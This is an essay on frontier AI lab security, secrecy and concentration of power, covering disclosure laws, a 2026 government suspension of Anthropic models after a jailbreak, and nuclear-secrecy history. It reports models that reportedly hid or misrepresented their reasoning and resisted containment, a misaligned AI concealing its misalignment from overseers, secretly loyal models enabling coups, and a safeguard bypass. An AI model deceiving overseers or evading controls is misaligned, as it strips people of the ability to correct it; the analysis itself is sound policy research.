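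Clearances create a second difficulty at SL5. If the American government decides who may enter a lab, it also controls who can audit it, and officials from the EU's AI Office may not qualify even though European law entitles them to information. Export controls can already restrict what foreign nationals may see. Vetting is also slow. If it takes six months and Larkfield replaces its best model every three, an auditor who applies when a model is released won't be cleared until two newer models have come out. A standing team of auditors who already have clearances would avoid this delay.

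Most of these losses come from protecting insights, so a lab that guarded its weights at level 5 but its insights only at level 3 would avoid them. Auditors would still have to work inside the facility to run or inspect an internal model, but they could read documents from several teams and interview people across the company. However, Larkfield would have to accept that a capable state could probably learn its methods.

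## Does lab secrecy concentrate power?

Rules that stop auditors from combining what they learn in different compartments don't apply to a lab's leaders, who can see into all of them. In a heavily compartmentalised lab, only a handful of people would know what the newest AI can do and how the company uses it.

### The argument against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued against such secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He uses "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.

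1. There is a good chance that a company will train an AGI before 2030.
2. At first, only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff will know what it can do. AI will do much of the research, so the project will need fewer people than earlier secret projects did.
3. The leaders will try to prolong the secrecy while the AGI helps them build better systems. They will fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder and a government that shuts them down.
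4. A few dozen people will therefore have to work out whether the newest AI can be trusted. An equally small group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their warnings to act on.
5. If that group misjudges the AI, it will give wide powers to a system that may be working to keep anyone from noticing the mistake.
6. If the AI really is obedient, the group will control something far more capable than anyone else has, and could use it to take over the government.

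Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned AI that its overseers believe is aligned. But he also worries that decent leaders with an obedient AI would be tempted to misuse it in smaller ways than a coup. They might ask it how to avoid a trial over risks they had taken earlier. The press office might want to use it against the company's critics, and the security team might want to use it to identify employees who leak.

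A company might be able to hide such a project, despite its visible data centres, its need to raise money and the hundreds of engineers who might notice. In satellite photographs, a data centre full of AI researchers looks like one that serves customers. The company can pay its bills by selling an older model. AI researchers are also better at keeping secrets than human ones, because the company can read everything they write and erase their memory afterwards. Still, a company would probably find it easier to hide how it uses a powerful model than to hide that it has one.

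Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He expected that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, and that whoever cut the most corners would win. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what American labs have even if the American public doesn't. He also used to believe that the way to keep AGI from bad people was for good people to get it first. He now expects things to be chaotic enough that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power.

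He also thinks he was wrong to treat openness as all or nothing. He now favours a compromise that keeps the weights away from terrorists but tells the public what the latest systems can do. Once a lab's models reached certain scores, it would publish its best internal results on every important ability. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it isn't endangering people, and its staff could criticise it publicly without permission. The same few people would still make the decisions, but he estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking their reasoning.

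A lab could do all this while guarding its weights very strictly, because outside researchers would only query the models. But ISL4 would rule some of it out, because it restricts what researchers may publish and post.

### Security that binds insiders

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) express a similar fear in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, their refusal matters less. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the systems best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

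Yet they want strong information security as one of the defences, to stop people from planting secret loyalties in a model or getting unauthorised access to versions without safeguards. But they also want labs to be less secretive, by publishing what their models can do and sharing the strongest capabilities with several independent institutions.

Suppose Larkfield's chief executive wants its next model to favour him whenever it advises a minister. He has to secretly add examples to the training data or replace the finished weights with an altered version. If the rules on joint approval, signed weights and tamper-proof logs apply to him too, he will need accomplices and will probably leave traces. These controls also hinder a foreign spy. Limiting what each employee can see of Larkfield's work hinders the spy too, but it helps the chief executive, because fewer people see enough to become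 suspicious.

Suppose each person who knows enough to recognise wrongdoing at a lab has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.8% if 300 people know, but only 45% if 30 do. If software that monitors staff for leaks halves each person's chance of reporting, the overall chance for the group of 30 falls to 26%. Real employees talk to one another, so the true figures could be higher or lower. The same arithmetic applies to the risk that somebody passes a secret to a competitor. Restricting information to a small group therefore suppresses both kinds of disclosure, unless the lab gives everyone in the group a safe way to reach someone outside it.

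### Models that never leave the building

Labs already have better models than their customers do. When Kokotajlo wrote his essay, he guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. At the rate of progress METR measured in November 2026, that head start would give insiders models with time horizons 1.8 to 5.7 times as long as those of the models the public knows about. If progress sped up until horizons doubled every two months, they would be 2.8 to 23 times as long.

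OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. If an AI can do the work of a good researcher, a company may gain more by keeping it to develop its next model than by renting it to competitors. The report warns that a company could keep reinvesting such gains and accumulate enormous power without anyone outside detecting it.

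In late 2026, labs held models back mostly for safety reasons. More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and offering outsiders only products built on them, such as tools for science or business.

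An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, since unreleased models carried it out. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already explained why testing before release is not enough. Such testing suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but an AI model can do harm while the lab is still its only user.

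Internal-only use would also have the real benefit of keeping the model from criminals, but it would give a few executives sole use of a model that might be the best in the world at hacking and strategy. Several of the employees who spoke to Mills thought their executives didn't appreciate how serious the risks were. This kind of concentration doesn't require secrecy, because the public may know that a model exists and still have no say in what its owner does with it.

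### Would weaker security make labs more open?

Labs with poor security aren't consistently open about their capabilities, which is evidence against the idea that security causes secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, and both have strong models that they haven't released. OpenAI kept GPT-4 to itself in 2022, when security at the labs was even weaker. Kokotajlo's essay describes labs keeping secrets to avoid a backlash, competitors and a shutdown, and none of these motives depends on how well a lab guards its weights.

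Poor security can encourage secrecy. If a lab has a model that can hack into banks and stores it on servers that a competent gang could break into, announcing what the model can do would attract the gang. With better security, the lab could be more open. A lab can also disclose a model's abilities while controlling access to it, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos Preview and described its hacking abilities but restricted who could use it.

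But security can increase secrecy in other ways. Keeping out spies and thieves lets a lab's leaders choose whether to disclose information that could otherwise be stolen. Siloing information reduces the number of employees who could disclose it. Security also gives a lab an excuse to hide other things. The table separates what must be kept secret for security from what a lab would have reason to hide anyway.

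| What a lab might hide | Does guarding the weights require it? | Why might the lab hide it anyway? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaps in its defences | Yes, until it repairs them | Embarrassment |
| How it trained a model | No, though guarding insights does | Competition |
| Test scores of its internal models | No | To surprise competitors or avoid regulation |
| How much of its research AI does | No | To keep investors, rivals and officials guessing |
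| Who may use its strongest model, and for what | No, apart from details that would help an intruder choose a target | To keep a free hand |
| Accidents and misbehaviour | Only the details that would help an attacker | Lawsuits and bad publicity |

Most of the secrecy that would help a small group gain power is in the bottom four rows, and weight security requires little of that secrecy. Security's effect on concentration of power depends on how much secrecy it adds to what labs would keep anyway. If Larkfield would hide a model for five months with poor security and for six with good security, security adds one month of concealment, and Larkfield's other motives account for the rest. Nobody has measured the real numbers. The labs' behaviour so far suggests that commercial motives and fear of regulation account for most of their secrecy, and that security adds to it mainly by creating silos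 and giving labs a convenient excuse.

### Theft as a check on power

Leaky security is a poor safeguard against lab leaders keeping AGI to themselves, because the model would probably be stolen by foreign intelligence services or criminals. The judges, journalists, opposition politicians and rival scientists who could hold Larkfield's leaders to account don't break into data centres. If a dictatorship copies the weights, it can use them to watch its own citizens, while Larkfield's executives keep everything they had before. Two small groups then have the power that one held alone, and the second may be worse than the first.

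A thief inside the country could be as dangerous as a foreign one. An army faction planning a coup would want a version of the model that doesn't refuse to help, so *AI-Enabled Coups* treats unauthorised access as a danger.

If an employee published the weights, power would spread more widely but still unequally, because Larkfield would have far more computers than almost anyone else. The newspaper investigating Larkfield would gain a useful assistant, but Larkfield could run millions of them. Terrorists would also have the model. Supervised access would give the newspaper much the same help without that danger.

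### What labs have to disclose now

On paper, California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, comes close to Kokotajlo's compromise because it combines security with some public disclosure. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, developers must publish a framework covering both how they secure unreleased weights and how they govern internal use of their models.

Disclosures about particular models are weaker when a developer keeps a model to itself, which is when secrecy is most dangerous. A developer must publish a report on a new model before making it available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). If Larkfield never offers the model to anyone else, it doesn't have to publish a report. It must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't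 see these summaries. They are normally due every three months, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, and time horizons now grow by nearly 80% in that time.

The disclosures that California's SB 53 requires might not reveal a grab for power. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. An executive who uses AI to gain leverage over politicians may never cause such an incident. Developers can also redact parts of their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

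Elsewhere, too, officials learn more than the public does. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, contrasts California's public reports with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to disclose similar information directly to regulators. Regulators can act on confidential reports about a reckless company, but such reports are much less useful if the officials who read them are among the people to fear. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests letting states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would at least give the information to officials who answer to different voters.

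New York and Illinois have followed California. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register with New York by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little for a company of that size. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). An audit reveals more than a published report if the auditor can see the internal models.

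Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts their protection among SB 53's main innovations. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed it. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If an ordinary engineer at Larkfield notices that the chief executive has an unlogged copy of the model, SB 53 may not protect her, though general employment law may. SB 53 also protects only reports to certain recipients, such as the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act, so a researcher who took a concern to METR or a newspaper would need protection from another law.

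In November 2026 California officials proposed to go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for independent testing throughout training and development, more transparency about AI that does AI research, and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors. These rules would cover a model that never goes on sale, but they are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California needs stronger evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the details, so readers may not learn where an incident happened.

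### What rivals would learn

Disclosure helps competitors to some extent. They can learn from a high score on a published test that a goal is within reach, which may point their researchers in the right direction and help them raise money. Kokotajlo replies that China very likely knows about American progress through spying, and that arguments about safety don't help anyone build AI faster. His point about safety arguments is stronger than his point about spying, because if a lab's security is good enough to keep spies out, Beijing will learn something new from its published scores. The spying point also doesn't apply to competing American companies, which have no intelligence agencies to tell them what they missed.

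Labs can still disclose facts that reveal little about their methods. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, sorts the useful facts into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Usage and governance matter most for concentration of power, because they cover who may give the strongest model instructions, what they use it for, and who can overrule them. For example, disclosing that Larkfield's chief executive needs the board's permission to use a model without safeguards would hardly help a competitor train its own model.

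Giving 10,000 researchers access is riskier, because a rival could use some of them for distillation. Suppose each may exchange a million tokens a month with the model, or 10 billion in total. That is more than half of the roughly 16 billion that the three Chinese developers may have collected from Claude. But a rival that recruited 50 of the researchers would get only 50 million tokens a month, or 0.5% of the total. Limits on each researcher's use, along with vetting and spot checks, would therefore remove much of the distillation risk. The limits don't help against someone who needs a single dangerous answer, so the lab would still need its filters for biology and other weapons research.

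A lab that discloses alone gives its competitors information and gets none back, so it has good reason to wait for a law that requires every lab to disclose. Under such a law, each lab also learns about the others, and none can hide a lead from the public. A reckless lab might then catch up with a careful one a little sooner. That risk is a reason to leave training methods out of the required reports, but not to leave out a model's existence or how its owner uses it.

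## Does strong security bring the state in, and on what terms?

A disclosure law gives the government information about a lab, but strong security can give the government a much larger role, because a lab that wants to keep out the most capable states needs things it can't buy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs may be unable to implement some of the measures at ISL4 and ISL5 without government help. They advise any lab that might one day want ISL5 to approach the national security agencies as early as possible.

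### What only a government can supply

A company can call an applicant's former employers and watch its own network for intruders, but it can't search intelligence files for the applicant's meetings with a foreign handler or read a foreign spy agency's plans. The government's contribution depends on what the lab wants to protect.

| What the lab needs | What a government can add | To protect weights | To protect insights |
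| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting of staff | Searches of official records, and formal clearances | For the few people who can reach the servers | For everyone who knows the insight |
| Threat intelligence | Warnings drawn from its own spying | Useful | Useful |
| Hardened sites | Approved designs, inspectors and armed protection | For the data centre | Also for offices and meeting rooms, and perhaps living quarters |
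| Safe supply chains | Knowledge of which suppliers a foreign state has compromised | For chips, servers and their software | Also for laptops and phones, with separate suppliers for each compartment |

The state therefore gains much more control over a lab that guards its insights than over one that guards only its weights. Suppose 40 people at Larkfield can reach the weights and 600 know something valuable about how it trains models. Vetting the 40 helps Larkfield, but a government that vets all 600 decides who may do research there, and an official could stall a project for months by not processing a form.

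Some kinds of government help create more dependence than others. A government can't take back a warning, but it can stop work by withdrawing a clearance or a building's approval. Shielded buildings take years to construct and accredit, so a lab has to commit to one before knowing who will be in power when it is ready.

### The June 2026 order

The US government's biggest intervention so far was at a lab whose security was far below SL5. It came ten days after the government had promised a much gentler approach in an executive order.

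The order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and let the director of the NSA decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. One clause says that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump had delayed an earlier version, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China.

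On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations, to use in defending software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the matter reached the government almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with the White House about something else. Officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

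The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

The formal letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), citing a US official, reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to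 say that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The letter gave no reason, but according to News Times (2026), it cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the government's case in public the next day. He said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. He also said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the order was a reluctant last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's.

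Anthropic considered the jailbreak trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it found were few, minor, and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, no developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

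More than 100 security experts and executives took Anthropic's side in an open letter. SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the group. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the jailbreak only allowed code review, which defenders do every day. They also warned against taking the best tools away from defenders without a good reason. The claim that the models are "not uniquely good" weakens this warning, since defenders would lose little if other models were nearly as good. It also weakens the government's case, because a ban on Fable 5 did nothing about attackers who could use those other models.

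### How it ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. By 16 June the talks had stalled, and the NSA and CAISI later rejected Anthropic's first proposed changes. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the technical fix, a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had by then tried to reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the results fit the account of Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it had shared the report. She told Axios that the researchers had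 found flaws by asking what any defender would ask.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier and broader access to its most capable models, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for the government's research. The June order had described early access as voluntary, but in practice it was now one of the conditions for Anthropic to get its product back on sale. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that the controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight. The order's clause against compulsory licensing didn't prevent this, because it limits only what that part of the order authorises and doesn't affect export law.

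### Was security the reason?

The jailbreak probably set the timing of the intervention more than it explains it. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos Preview, the earlier model, and the government had approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic, but the episode damaged trust. (SK Telecom, which some reports named, said there was no basis for linking it to China.)

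Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a related motive for the limits. According to a single unnamed source, officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

The government also had reason to fear the model itself. A US official confirmed that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing on 11 June, the day before the order, when he cited the head of the NSA as saying that the model had broken into almost all of those systems within hours. An official who knew this would have found little reassurance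 in the jailbreak being narrow.

There is also evidence of a grudge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In response, the administration told federal agencies to stop using them and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is fighting in court. When the June order came, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated it. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and another official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level.

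Security concerns very likely caused the intervention, since a grudge against Anthropic alone wouldn't explain why OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was also on hold in early July while the company held daily technical talks about its release. The main concerns were who had access to Mythos and what it could do to government networks. The jailbreak gave officials an occasion to act and a public justification. Hostility may well explain the harshness of the response, such as the 90-minute deadline and a ban on all foreigners to deal with one bypass.

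None of these concerns was about stolen weights. Even if Anthropic had guarded its weights at SL5, Amazon's researchers could have sent Fable 5 the same requests and got the same answers. The case is therefore poor evidence that strong weight security draws in the state, which became involved because of a powerful model at a lab with fairly weak security. Better control over customers might even have kept officials calmer, since the suspected Chinese access was through an account.

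The order fits export law badly for the same reason. Rozenshtein explains that American export rules cover "technology" as well as goods, and that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Model weights fit this definition best, and a Biden administration rule briefly put them on the control list until Trump rescinded the rule. But when customers use a model over the internet, its weights never leave the lab's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered such remote use, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also expresses doubt that offering access to a model counts as releasing technology. The dispute ended in a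 deal that did not settle the legal question.

### Staff without American passports

Rozenshtein points out that a rule limited to weights would mostly have affected staff. It could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards the government was complaining about. He also warns that lasting controls would make it very hard for American labs to recruit the foreign talent their lead depends on.

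American labs rely heavily on people from abroad. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, traced the backgrounds of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those who studied abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the share without an American passport is lower than the share with a foreign first degree.

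The export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, whereas a US security clearance normally requires citizenship. A Canadian researcher with a green card could therefore work on an export-controlled model at Larkfield but would have to leave her project if Larkfield moved it into an ISL5 compartment.

Clearance rules could set a lab back more by excluding researchers than theft would by exposing its secrets. If they excluded 30% of Larkfield's researchers and slowed its research by 20%, the slowdown would use up the five-month lead from the earlier example in 25 months. Someone who expects the decisive period within a year could still accept that trade, but over five years it would be a bad one. The calculation also omits the risk that researchers dismissed because they might pass on a lab's methods will take those methods to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who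 had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile programme.

Officials have reason to worry about foreign pressure on staff, since a government can threaten relatives who still live under its rule. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Chinese engineer at Google with stealing AI trade secrets. But citizenship is a crude test of loyalty. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI were American citizens with clearances, and both spied for Moscow for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe clearances as a more direct defence against planted spies than compartments are, though imperfect.

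The talent argument is a strong objection to ISL5 but a very weak one to weight security. If 12 of the 40 people with access to Larkfield's weights fail to get clearances, Larkfield can give their duties to others, and all 12 can keep using the model through an interface. The June order was harsher on foreign staff because it covered use of the models as well as possession of the weights.

### One national project or several labs?

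If every lab needs its own hardened buildings and cleared staff, one shared site may seem simpler. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Earlier that year, Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government would be running such a project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading labs merging into it more or less voluntarily. He thinks start-ups can't keep superintelligence safe from China and shouldn't be in charge of it.

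*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, examines whether merging Western AGI projects into one would be an improvement. Hadshar and Davidson reach no firm view on whether it would make theft less likely. A single project would give spies fewer places to break into and could get more help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a rival that saw the United States pooling its efforts might try harder to steal what the project produced.

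Some arithmetic shows how the two effects trade off. If each of three labs has an independent 30% chance of losing its best model in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one of them is about 66%. Let p be the merged project's chance of losing its model, and v the value of that model to the thief, compared with 1 for a model from a separate lab. Counting only the first theft, merging reduces the expected loss if

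p × v < 0.66.

If p stays at 30% and v at 1, merging cuts the loss by more than half. But if spies concentrate on the single target and raise p to 45%, and the labs' combined methods make the model one and a half times as valuable, the loss is 0.675 and merging no longer reduces it. Nobody knows the real values, so Hadshar and Davidson's uncertainty seems right.

Supporters of a merger have a better argument, which is that it would end racing between American labs. Keeping out foreign spies doesn't protect a lab from pressure by domestic competitors, but a merger would remove those competitors. The project could then use its whole lead over foreign rivals for safety work, if its managers chose to. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a national project couldn't be hidden from satellites and that other states would treat it as a bid for dominance, which would invite the sabotage their theory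 predicts.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose merging the labs into a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. With several labs, a researcher who thinks her employer is reckless can move to another, and a government that dislikes one lab's terms can buy from its competitor. A single project would remove both options. The need for state help with security is a weak reason to merge, because the government could get much of the same security benefit by helping three labs separately. It could send all of them the same warnings and lend each one inspectors, though it would have to protect three sites instead of one.

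### Help, authority and conflicts of interest

Without any state help, labs would have to give up on keeping out the best foreign intelligence agencies, as Anthropic has in effect conceded. But government help doesn't guarantee security, since Mythos found vulnerabilities in the government's own classified systems.

Some people welcome state involvement for its own sake. They think that if AI could decide wars or put millions out of work, elected officials should control it, because nobody voted for the head of Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei partly agrees. A few days before the order, he wrote that the government should have the power to block a dangerous model after outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. So even Anthropic, which lost its models for 19 days, accepts public authority over releases. It objected that the government published no standard and gave no written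 evidence.

The NSA's several roles create a further difficulty. It decides which models count as covered, it judged Anthropic's repairs inadequate, and it is an obvious source of warnings about foreign spies. If Larkfield found an intruder on its servers and asked the NSA for advice, it would be telling an agency with influence over its next release that its security had failed. It might keep quiet instead, and then the agency couldn't warn the other labs. Officials could reduce this problem by separating the people who help labs with break-ins from those who judge releases, and by barring the first group from passing on what they learn except in an emergency.

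China has proposed a different boundary for state control. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad but not one that lets foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

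On paper, the Chinese draft is more predictable than the American order, which singled out one company and took effect the same evening. But a published list doesn't limit what Chinese officials can demand informally, so it is weak evidence of how free Chinese labs are. The draft also treats possessing a model separately from using it. A Chinese developer could keep selling a model's outputs to customers in Singapore but would need permission to put the weights on a server there. The American order barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from even querying a model they had helped to build.

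## What does nuclear secrecy show about the costs?

Rules on exporting AI are new, but the United States has kept much of its nuclear technology secret for eighty years, so historians have had time to compare the benefits and harms of that secrecy. The fullest history is Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021). After a decade of archival research for the book, he writes that he still doesn't know whether nuclear secrecy works. Two reviewers in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book among historians, had hoped for a firmer answer.

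### From a physicists' pact to a law

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any official asked them to. In 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms can split and release energy, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues outside Germany to stop publishing on chain reactions, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, and when Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that winter, the details were not published until after the war, according to Bernstein's *Secrets*.

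This voluntary silence did little harm and may have achieved a lot. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians dispute how much this delayed them, since some German scientists understood the problem with the graphite. But according to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, the silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. He noticed that nuclear articles had suddenly vanished from American journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and told Stalin.

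In March 1942 President Roosevelt demanded "absolute secrecy" for the bomb project. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials took this as a mandate to hide even the project's existence. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from that autumn, introduced secrecy oaths, codenames, background checks and compartmentalization. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, sought a compromise there between Groves's compartmentalization and the free discussion that most of his scientists wanted.

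Days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the government published the Smyth Report, a detailed official history of the project. Officials hoped that telling the public a good deal would stop people from looking for more. The report concentrated on physics, which scientists abroad could work out anyway, and left out most of the engineering. As Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues note, this emphasis encouraged the mistaken belief that the bomb depended on a scientific secret.

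The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secret all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, unless the government decided to release it. The Act called this information "restricted data". Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out at home. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, traces the provision to changes a congressional committee made in April 1946, not long after the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada.

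### What the spies took

According to Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015), Groves's security staff read mail and listened to telephone calls at Los Alamos but caught no spies there. At least four spies worked at the laboratory, and *Oscar Seborer*, a paper from its historians, lists them as Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Seborer. Historians identified Seborer only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019). Groves later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at keeping secrets from the press, allies and legislators than at catching spies.

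The secrets also leaked through Britain, which exchanged information with the Americans. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Britain was Moscow's main source on the Manhattan Project for a couple of years.

The most important material reached Moscow in three stages:

| When | What Moscow received | What the Soviet side did with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1941 | A British report concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible | Nothing for about a year |
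| Autumn 1945 | American production rates for uranium-235 and plutonium, and a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb | Built a close copy and tested it in August 1949 |
| Late 1940s | Early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb | Started its own research, but pursued an unworkable design until 1954 |

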